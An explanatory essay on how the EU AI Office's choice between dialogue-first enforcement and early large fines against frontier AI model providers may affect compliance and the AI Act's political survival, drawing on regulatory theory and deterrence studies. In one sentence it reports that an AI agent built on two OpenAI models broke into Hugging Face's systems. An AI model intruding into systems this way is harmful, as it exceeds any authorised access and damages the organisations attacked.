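# How enforcement strategy against frontier AI model providers affects whether the rules survive politically

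## The obligations, who enforces them, and what counts as survival

The EU's AI Act is a law that sets rules for AI systems and the models they are built on. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. One chapter covers frontier model providers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and put them on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, has been able to investigate and fine them.

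A regulator with new powers can start by talking to companies and penalize them only when talk fails, or it can impose large fines early to show that breaches cost money. The choice affects how companies behave. It may also affect the law itself, because companies and foreign governments react to enforcement, and legislators can weaken or repeal the law.

### What a provider must do

The Act calls the regulated product a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough threshold, the Commission's guidelines count a model as GPAI if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps), according to the Commission release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

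The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the wording of July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the opt-outs that rights holders declare. It must also publish a summary of its training content on a template from the AI Office. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk".

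Frontier models are those classed as posing systemic risk. A systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also notify the Commission that they are developing such a model. The Commission's list of large-scale harms to address, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*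 (2026) repeats, includes cyberattacks, people losing control of a model, manipulation that harms people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

Much of this wording is open to interpretation, so the supervisor largely decides what counts as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity or as testing that reflects "the state of the art". The AI Office alone supervises GPAI models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In law, the AI Office is the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Commission also proposes EU legislation and conducts EU trade policy.

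### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Thirteen independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to make the open wording usable, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few providers with systemic-risk models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, replaces it. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, such a company can also expect more information requests, and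 more detailed ones.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign the code of practice. The European Commission's current list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Such a company gives up the legal certainty that signatories enjoy, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta had signed none of the code as of 30 July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta argued that the rules stifle innovation, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. The best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek,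 are also missing from the list.

### The dates and the maximum fine

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the office on meeting the standards. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, impose fines and, in extreme cases, make a provider restrict or recall a model.

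*Article 111* gives providers longer, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. Any fine for breaching the model duties in the first year of enforcement would therefore have to concern a newer model. Frontier model providers replace their main models so often that the exception covers little of what they now sell. Lawyers can still argue over whether it applies, and the law firm WSGR advises providers to document which of their models the rules already cover.

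*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure that the Commission has requested. (The article has no lower tier for withheld information and refused access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.) Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum is 4% under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or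 increase the fine.

All of this remained in place after the first round of amendments. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the GPAI dates or the fine for model providers.

### Four tests of survival

A law can stop mattering without being repealed, so political survival is better judged by four tests: whether the text remains in force, whether its scope is intact, whether the enforcer has staff and money, and whether the enforcer uses its powers. A law can fail any one of these tests and pass the rest, and most of the examples already come from the AI Act.

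Article 4 of the Act originally obliged every company that provides or deploys AI systems to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The AI part of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the text so that they need only take measures that support the development of that literacy. The same companies are still bound, and no authority lost money or powers, but the change removed the standard against which an authority could have found a breach.

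Machinery is an example of lost scope. The text of the requirements for high-risk AI has changed little, but the European Union moved machinery from one annex list to another, so for most purposes the requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching rules into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Under the postponed timetable, the Act's own rules would have reached machinery on that date anyway, so the loss is small if the Commission meets the deadline. The Omnibus also widened scope in places. It gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a provider builds on its own GPAI model, and it banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

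Funding is still undecided. The Omnibus contains a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the annual budget can override it. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU budget for 2027. If the budget leaves them out, the AI Act and the office's powers will stay the same, but the office will handle fewer cases. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone.

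The year from August 2025 to August 2026 shows what a law looks like without the use of enforcement powers. The duties bound every provider of a new model and the office had staff, yet no company faced formal action for doing nothing. Legislators designed that year as a grace period with an end date, but a regulator that has powers and doesn't use them leaves its law in the same condition indefinitely.

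A regulator can use its powers without issuing fines. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the DSA taking effect for large platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they began receiving information requests and preliminary findings, which is plausible, although he offers no measurements. Measuring enforcement by fines alone would imply that there was none in the DSA's first year, which is plainly wrong.

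The tests also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Amendments appear in the Official Journal and budgets are public, but a request that the regulator never sent leaves no record. Anyone who judges a law by its text will therefore overestimate how well an unenforced law has survived. A law must survive to succeed, but it may pass all four tests without making any model safer if providers hand over paperwork with nothing usable in it.

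### The two strategies

Persuasion-first enforcement starts with dialogue and advice and moves to heavier measures only if the company does not comply. Under an early-fine strategy, the regulator imposes large fines soon after its powers begin. Supporters of this strategy expect the fines to lead other companies to comply without facing cases of their own.

The AI Office's approach is close to persuasion. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office has since gone one legal step further by issuing formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

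Pressure in the other direction comes mostly from researchers and civil-society groups, who wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen before the enforcement powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years" and that the Commission should use its powers "actively and early". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a second open letter, sent in November, which called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of measures, up to market removal and fines. As reported, neither letter proposes starting with a large fine. The first mentions penalties "in appropriate circumstances", and the second calls for escalation in steps. The current dispute over the AI Act is therefore about how long dialogue may last before stronger measures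 follow, which is a narrower question than the choice between the two pure strategies.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

If a regulator imposes heavy fines and the legislature cuts back the law two years later, that is weak evidence that the fines caused the cutback, for several reasons that all apply to the AI Act.

Regulators choose an enforcement strategy partly in response to politics. Shortly before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Officials who expect that reaction may well prefer dialogue. If hostile politics also leads to amendments, gentle enforcement will be followed by a weaker law without having caused it. A regulator with solid political backing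 may fine early and keep its law, and people will credit the fines for a result that the backing produced. The AI Office's position inside the Commission makes the effects of politics and enforcement harder to separate, since one institution picks the enforcement strategy, answers the trade threats and drafts the amendments.

A company that refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, is also a likelier target for a large fine than one that signed and cooperated. The Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine under Article 101, and companies outside the Code can expect closer questioning from the start. If a company that refused to sign is fined and then appeals and lobbies against the Act, it may have opposed the Act anyway. Comparing fined with unfined companies would therefore overstate how much fines provoke opposition, because some of the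 hostility came before the fine.

Outside events can outweigh both effects. Days before the powers began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The EU now hopes a weakened Trump will be easier to bring into a global AI agreement, according to a Financial Times article summarised by Uuk. If pressure on the AI Act eases in 2027, the AI Office's conduct may have had little to do with it.

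The Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office could fine any model provider, so no such fine can have provoked it. The official reasons were delays in technical standards and national authorities, and a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. But companies can also lobby against fines they only expect, so the timing does not rule out enforcement as a motive. Firmer evidence would come from a regulator that changed its approach while the law and the companies stayed the same, or from companies with similar attitudes that got different treatment. There are only a handful of frontier model providers, so the AI Act will not produce many such pairs of companies.

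## Starting with persuasion and escalating

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the standard argument for starting with persuasion. Braithwaite had studied how inspectors deal with coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. At the time, most regulators believed in persuasion, while most academics who studied regulation believed in punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needs both, and should try persuasion first, punish a company that takes advantage of it, and return to persuasion once the company reforms. They call this tit-for-tat, after the game-theory strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats and then answering in kind.

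Companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that never punishes. But many managers obey the law because it is the law, or because they take pride in running a decent business, and a regulator that treats them as cheats insults them and loses their cooperation. The same manager can behave either way at different times, so the regulator can't sort companies in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. This was Bowles's impression rather than a measurement, but their theory depends on something like it being true.

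### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid orders a regulator's measures from frequent and mild at the base to rare and severe at the top. The table lists the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's example from the base up, each next to the AI Office's closest power. The powers match the steps only loosely, since a request for information is not a reprimand.

| Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Closest power of the AI Office |
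|---|---|
| Persuasion | Technical compliance dialogue |
| Warning letter | Request for information |
| Civil fine | Fine |
| Criminal prosecution | None |
| Plant shutdown or temporary suspension of a licence | Order to restrict a model |
| Permanent loss of the licence | Order to recall a model |

The AI Office's evaluations and corrective measures fall between a request for information and a fine.

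The severe measures at the top are supposed to make the mild ones work, mainly by making it less rewarding to stall. If enforcement is a negotiation, a company gains by holding out, because it at least postpones its costs and may win concessions. That gain shrinks when delay leads to the next sanction up. A long ladder of sanctions also makes it hard for a company to work out which ones the regulator could really use, so the regulator can bluff. And the threat helps people inside the company who already want to comply. One nursing-home administrator told Braithwaite's team that without inspectors the managers would have no power over the owner.

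Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect a taller pyramid, with harsher sanctions at the top, to let regulators resolve more cases by persuasion at the base. Their evidence is a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" but admit that the survey could not measure whether they achieved their goals, so an agency that was afraid to use its powers would look the same in these data as one that rarely needed to.

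They also describe a second pyramid, for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation up to detailed rules with automatic punishment. Companies cooperate with self-regulation because they expect lawmakers to tighten the rules if it fails. That expectation is weaker in the EU after the Digital Omnibus.

### Scholz's repeated game

The political scientist John Scholz had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier without assuming that anyone is public-spirited. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any single round by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Scholz based his numbers on two California pollution cases. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on a production change that cut emissions by roughly 100 tons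 a year and cost the company about $2 million a year. In the other, they fought in court, emissions fell by at best 75 tons, and the company paid more than $3 million. For situations where only one side cooperates, Scholz assumed that a company that cheats a trusting regulator pays $1 million, and one that complies but still faces a regulator that insists on every rule pays $4 million.

In a single round, the company does better by cheating. If the game continues, it has to weigh the gain from cheating now against worse treatment later. Suppose a company earns 3 in every round when it complies, 5 in the round when it cheats, and 1 in every round after that, because the regulator punishes it permanently. Let w be the weight the company puts on the next round compared with this one, so that money two rounds away counts w × w, and so on.

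- Complying forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).
- Cheating is worth 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when w, the weight a company gives to future payoffs, is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what the company gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs when it gets away with cheating and when it is being punished. Scholz put w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on a cost of capital of around 20%, so most companies would comply.

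Scholz points out that permanent punishment gives a blacklisted company no reason to reform. Tit-for-tat forgives, but a company can exploit this by cheating, complying for one round to end the punishment, and cheating again. To prevent this, companies must care more about the future. If a company earns 0 in the round in which it complies under punishment, the weight it must give to future payoffs rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

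The regulator can lower the threshold by making cooperation cheaper. In another of Scholz's examples, letting cooperative companies meet the goal at 10% lower cost reduces the threshold from 0.67 to 0.23. The Code of Practice may work as a concession of this kind for the providers that sign it.

### When the law may not last

Scholz's weight combines the ordinary discount on later money with the company's estimate of the probability that there will be another round. He treated another round as nearly certain for as long as the company and the agency survive. For a law under political attack, it makes sense to separate the discount from the probability. The following illustration is not from Scholz's article.

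Let w be the discount alone, and let s be the probability that the law still exists in the next round. If the law disappears, the company earns the same whether or not it complied before, so that case drops out of the comparison. The condition becomes w × s ≥ 0.5. If w is 0.9, the company will comply only if it thinks the law has at least about a 0.56 probability of surviving each round. Against a forgiving regulator, that threshold is about 0.74.

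Few people would put the AI Act's chance of lasting another year as low as 0.56, but a round can be longer than a year. Scholz suggests measuring it by the time the regulator needs to find out what the company did. If that takes three years and the company's weight on the future is 0.9 a year, the law needs about a 0.88 chance of surviving each year. The slower the investigations, the more compliance depends on the law's political prospects. A company that expects the enforcer to lose its staff or stop using its powers has the same reason to cheat as one that expects repeal.

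Doubt about whether the rules will survive can weaken compliance before anything changes. Scholz found that if companies expect a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, they have reason to stop cooperating some time before it arrives. A believable rumour that legislators will cut the fines next year can therefore weaken compliance this year, even if the fines stay the same.

Scholz left politics out of the game, so its companies can comply or cheat but can't lobby. A real provider can also try to lower s. The game therefore explains why a law's prospects affect compliance, but it doesn't show whether dialogue or large fines would improve those prospects.

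### The political case for persuasion

The political argument for starting with persuasion is that it preserves companies' goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on earlier work by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that regulators who rely mostly on punishment provoke an organised culture of resistance, in which companies share methods of legal counterattack and teach them to new managers. If that is right, a regulator that fines everyone early pushes companies that would have cooperated into resisting alongside the evaders. But Ayres and Braithwaite do not document companies going from resisting inspectors to campaigning to amend the law, which is a bigger step.

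Persuasion also gets the regulator information. Braithwaite's team found that staff in Australian and American nursing homes tipped off friendly inspectors on almost every visit, while inspectors who acted like police officers learned little. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators have to rely more on persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI is an obvious example, since the providers' own engineers do much to define what good testing is. Relying on the providers' expertise also gives them influence over the regulator, which is partly why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups involved in regulation.

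Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a fine looks fairer and more legitimate after a company has ignored a warning. It seems reasonable to infer that politicians should also find such a fine easier to defend, especially when a foreign government calls it an attack on its companies.

Allan Fels, who chaired Australia's competition regulator from 1995 to 2003, believed nearly the opposite. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) describes how he publicised cases aggressively. He argued that the publicity won support from the public and small businesses, which made it harder for big companies to get the law softened behind closed doors. Big companies and their lawyers replied that he was destroying goodwill. If Fels was right, quiet dialogue is politically dangerous, because nobody outside the industry can see the regulator doing anything.

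### Objections and replies

A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air will almost never use it, and the stations know that. Ayres and Braithwaite raise this problem and argue that regulators need enough sanctions to have a proportionate response to every offence. The AI Office formally meets this condition, since it can set a fine anywhere below the ceiling. But even a small fine on an American company may provoke a large political reaction, in which case intermediate sanctions would be nearly as politically damaging to the Commission as the most severe ones.

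**Making threats credible.** Keith Hawkins studied British water-pollution inspectors who could threaten only trivial fines, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this bluff would last long in a more litigious country. They suggest that a regulator can build its reputation with one famous case against a powerful company, brought when the regulator has political support. It has to win, because losing would expose the bluff. Scholz also conceded that a reputation for toughness may be critical when a rule is new.

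The most serious objection for the AI Office is that the pyramid depends on political backing from the start, while goodwill and legitimacy are supposed to build that backing over time. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that companies take little notice of a maximum penalty that the regulator lacks the political strength to impose. A new regulator that begins with dialogue therefore has to rely in its first years on a threat it has not yet carried out.

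A company that expects to meet the regulator only once has no reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this, but answer that continuing relationships are the norm and that punishing every one-off offence is too expensive. The objection matters little for frontier model providers, because the same few companies repeatedly release new models under one supervisor. A company that cares little about later encounters is more worrying. Scholz's example is a firm close to bankruptcy, but a provider that believes the next release will decide the market might behave the same way.

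**Honest error and evasion look alike.** Competent engineers can disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate, so the AI Office will see many honest mistakes. Scholz notes that inspectors rely on indirect signs such as managers' attitudes and the state of the equipment, and many American safety inspectors admitted that a company had fooled them at least once. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the regulator should assume honesty first. They imagine a taxpayer who has misread a rule. He fights an auditor who accuses him of cheating, but apologises and repays one who treats it as a mistake. His response to a polite correction also gives the regulator evidence of whether the mistake was honest. But this approach lets every real evader go unpunished at least once, which may be unacceptable when the model is dangerous.

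Escalation also requires available staff. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it had little capacity to adjust its inspections. A regulator with that problem can't move a company up the enforcement pyramid, even if the law allows it.

### Tests of the theory

Braithwaite tested part of the theory himself, and the result did not fit it well. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes. They asked the heads how likely the government was to discover a breach and to use each of its sanctions, and how much each sanction would hurt. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding. They then compared the answers with the homes' compliance with 31 quality standards, as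 inspectors rated it and as the heads reported it. They chose small organisations under one manager because simple deterrence should work best there.

The expected pain of punishment did not explain compliance. It did no better among owners, profit-making homes or managers with little belief in the standards. Only the perceived chance of detection by state governments had a fairly consistent effect. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) tested the question again with data on 410 homes inspected between 1988 and 1990. *Procedural Justice* (1996), a study of fairness in the same homes, describes both tests as finding that expected penalties did not generally explain compliance.

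These findings weaken the case for early fines, but also the claim that the threat of severe penalties keeps everyone compliant. It is doubtful how far they apply to frontier AI, because a home with about forty staff has no compliance department, whereas a frontier provider employs lawyers to calculate the risk of being penalized.

Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested escalation more directly by asking companies how a regulator had reacted to them, and how they had reacted in turn, over the course of an investigation. They found little tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. For a version built on restorative justice, an approach that puts repairing harm ahead of punishment, they found a small amount of evidence of better attitudes and none of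 better behaviour. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) offers one possible reason, which is that escalation may work only where the regulator can bring the law into line with what the regulated people think is right. That would be difficult with a company like Meta, which objects to the rules themselves.

The Australian Taxation Office is the usual example of a large agency that adopted the theory, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation* (2020) treats its compliance model as an early application. But the office adopted the model when it needed public cooperation for a new goods-and-services tax, so its choice is evidence that officials found the pyramid attractive, not that the pyramid raised compliance. Broader evidence comes from a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, which Braithwaite (2016) quotes with approval in *In Search of Donald Campbell*.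 The reviewers concluded that a mixture of measures probably has the biggest effect and that single measures have little or none. That supports having a full pyramid but is little help in deciding where on it to start.

None of these studies measured whether a law survived. The closest is Parker and Nielsen's survey of 999 large Australian businesses, carried out shortly after Fels retired. About 46% saw the competition regulator as threatening, 35% as unthreatening, and 19% as both tough and fair. Companies that saw it as unthreatening did less to manage compliance than those that saw it as threatening. Companies that saw it as tough and fair did about as much as the threatened ones and had better attitudes.

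One of those attitudes was resistance, the belief that business should fight for its rights and curb the regulator's power. It was lowest among companies that saw the regulator as tough and fair. Companies that saw it as unthreatening were no less resistant than companies that felt threatened, which is evidence against trying to win companies over by being gentle. The answers are self-reported and come from a single survey, so well-disposed companies may simply rate their regulator more kindly. A company's own resources explained more of its compliance management than its opinion of the regulator did.

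## Imposing large fines early

In Scholz's account, companies comply because they expect to deal with the regulator again. The case for large early fines starts from the simpler assumption that a company complies when the penalty it expects is larger than its gain from the breach. The standard source is *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. He used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion and white-collar offences.

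In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and money in other ways. The expected utility of the offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the fine, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the satisfaction that a given income brings. For a company that cares only about its average return, this simplifies to Y − p × f. Such a company complies when the expected fine, p × f, exceeds the gain.

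Catching more offenders costs the state money, because it takes investigators, lawyers and courts. Raising fines costs almost nothing, because a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few very heavily. That should appeal to the AI Office, which has 145 staff, but the AI Act's 3% ceiling on fines limits how far it can make up for rare fines with large ones. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Officials who fear a trade row may be just as reluctant to impose large fines.

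### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider with a turnover of €50 billion a year is considering whether to skip a safety evaluation to release a model on time. It estimates a 20% chance of being fined and a 70% chance that the fine would survive an appeal. It expects to pay any fine five years from now and discounts future money at 8% a year.

| Step | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
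| Maximum fine, 3% of €50 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Multiplied by a 20% chance of a fine | €300 million |
| Paid after five years, discounted at 8% a year | €204 million |
| Multiplied by a 70% chance of surviving the appeal | €143 million |

The company sells about €137 million a day, so the expected fine equals roughly one day of sales. If a proper evaluation delays the release by three weeks, the company sells about €2.9 billion in that time. Losing 5% of those sales would cost it about as much as the expected fine.

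On the same assumptions, the break-even point is 5% of three weeks' sales for a company of any size. Christoph's figure of more than €9 billion for Alphabet's maximum fine implies a turnover above €300 billion, or about €5.8 billion a week, which makes its expected fine about €860 million. But Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model is unlikely to cost it 5% of its total sales over those weeks. A company that sells little except AI models could easily lose that much, so the 3% ceiling deters it less than it deters a large, diversified company.

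The comparison is rough on both sides. Lost sales exceed lost profit, and some customers will buy three weeks later. The Commission also has to take account of the gravity and duration of the breach, so the actual fine may be far below the ceiling.

Speed matters less in this example than certainty. If the company had to pay after one year instead of five, the expected fine would rise from €143 million to €194 million. If the chance of a fine rose from 20% to 50%, it would rise to €357 million. Even a certain fine would be worth only about €715 million after the discount and the appeal, so a breach that gains more than that would still be profitable. The delay can also be longer than five years. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* reported that big tech companies had paid about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines that Ireland's data protection authority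 had imposed on them since 2018.

### Evidence on deterrence

The best evidence for fining early comes from American paper mills. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tracked 217 large mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996, using the monthly water pollution reports each mill had to file. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that fines work mainly through the regulator's reputation, because mills watch what happens to their neighbours.

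Jurisdictions averaged about nine mills each, so the effect doesn't need a large industry, which is encouraging for a regulator that supervises only a handful of companies. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance had no detectable effect, which is a problem for regulators that rely on warnings. An extra inspection did much less than an extra fine, but inspectors already visited each mill about once a year, and the monthly reports already revealed most violations. The AI Office knows far less about its companies, so an extra inspection may help it more.

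Part of a large fine's effect may come from publicity. In 2009, the US workplace-safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about serious violators, using a cutoff rule to choose which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that rule to isolate the effect of the publicity and found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to Duke University's summary, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, so they might react similarly, although nobody has tested this.

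The research as a whole is less encouraging than these two studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 eligible studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect corporate offending. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some other kinds of measures made offending worse. Studies without an experimental design or control variables were more likely to find an effect, so weak methods probably explain some of the apparent deterrence.

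*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the evidence to 80 effects from 58 studies. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, though not consistently. Braithwaite quoted this review in support of mixing measures.

These findings are consistent if fines deter best where it is clear what counts as a breach. A paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit, and the mill's own reports show whether it exceeded that limit. Corporate crime in general includes bribery, price-fixing and fraud, which are much harder to detect.

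### The political case for fining early

A first fine changes how likely other companies think they are to be fined. If they come to believe the chance is 50% rather than 20%, their expected cost from fines becomes two and a half times as high without any change to the law. A regulator that gains credibility this way may need fewer cases later, which matters when its budget is uncertain. Conversely, Christoph warns that if the AI Office's first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that it is unwilling to confront them.

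A fining decision would also set a precedent by showing every provider how the Commission interprets words such as "adequate". If the Court of Justice upheld the decision, that interpretation would be hard to change.

A fine is also visible, and Fels thought visible enforcement protected the law. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A public fine would give the law's natural defenders, like Benifei, evidence that it is being enforced.

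### The risks of fining early

Vague rules make bad first cases because the Commission has to prove intent or negligence, and when a rule is vague, honest errors are hard to tell from evasion. British regulators often avoid this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance only has to correct the failure going forward. If the AI Office fined a signatory over something the Code leaves open, it would be stricter than these regulators, and other companies would have less reason to sign.

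If the Commission rushed its investigation, the people drafting the provider's appeal would soon see the weaknesses in the case against it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted versions of every document in the Commission's file except internal papers.

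The Commission also gives up little legal power by waiting. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A breach that ended in autumn 2026 could lead to a fine in 2031, or as late as 2036 if the investigation continued. Political support may not last that long, which is a better reason to act early than the legal deadline.

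An early defeat in court would have the opposite effect to an early fine. If the Court of Justice cancelled the first decision, and companies then cut their estimate of a fine's chance of surviving an appeal from 70% to 40%, the expected fine in the example would fall from €143 million to €82 million for every provider at once. The regulator therefore risks its whole reputation on the first case, and Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to pick one it will win matters more than the timing.

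A large fine also turns the company that pays it into an opponent of the law. Shimshack and Ward (2019), who also found the strong effects in paper mills, note that regulators who impose sanctions face substantial political pressure from communities, industry and politicians. The fined company knows what it lost, while the people a safer model protects rarely know that they benefited. A new law has few organised supporters to answer the company's lobbyists, and a fine on an American company may also draw opposition from the US government. None of the deterrence studies weighed this opposition against the gain in compliance. They give good reason to think that a well-chosen fine makes other companies behave better, but almost no information about whether it helps the law survive.

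### Why frontier AI is different

Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that they do so only once or twice a year. This weakens the usual argument for large fines, Becker's, which is that detection is expensive. The AI Office can watch all of these companies, so the probability of detection can be fairly high at a modest cost. With so few companies, each case also matters more, and a fine on one provider is clearly relevant to the others.

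The ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so if a provider's sales triple in a year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's. But the ceiling could also grow during a long investigation if "preceding year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law. With growth of 30% a year for five years, the maximum in the example rises from €1.5 billion to about €5.6 billion, and the expected fine from €143 million to about €530 million. In theory, a fast-growing company therefore risks a larger fine from a slow regulator than from a quick one. However, growth also raises the value of releasing a model before competitors do.

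The scarcity of technical standards is a reason against early fines for substantive failings. A paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit on pollution, but nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for an adequate assessment of, for example, the risk of losing control of a model.

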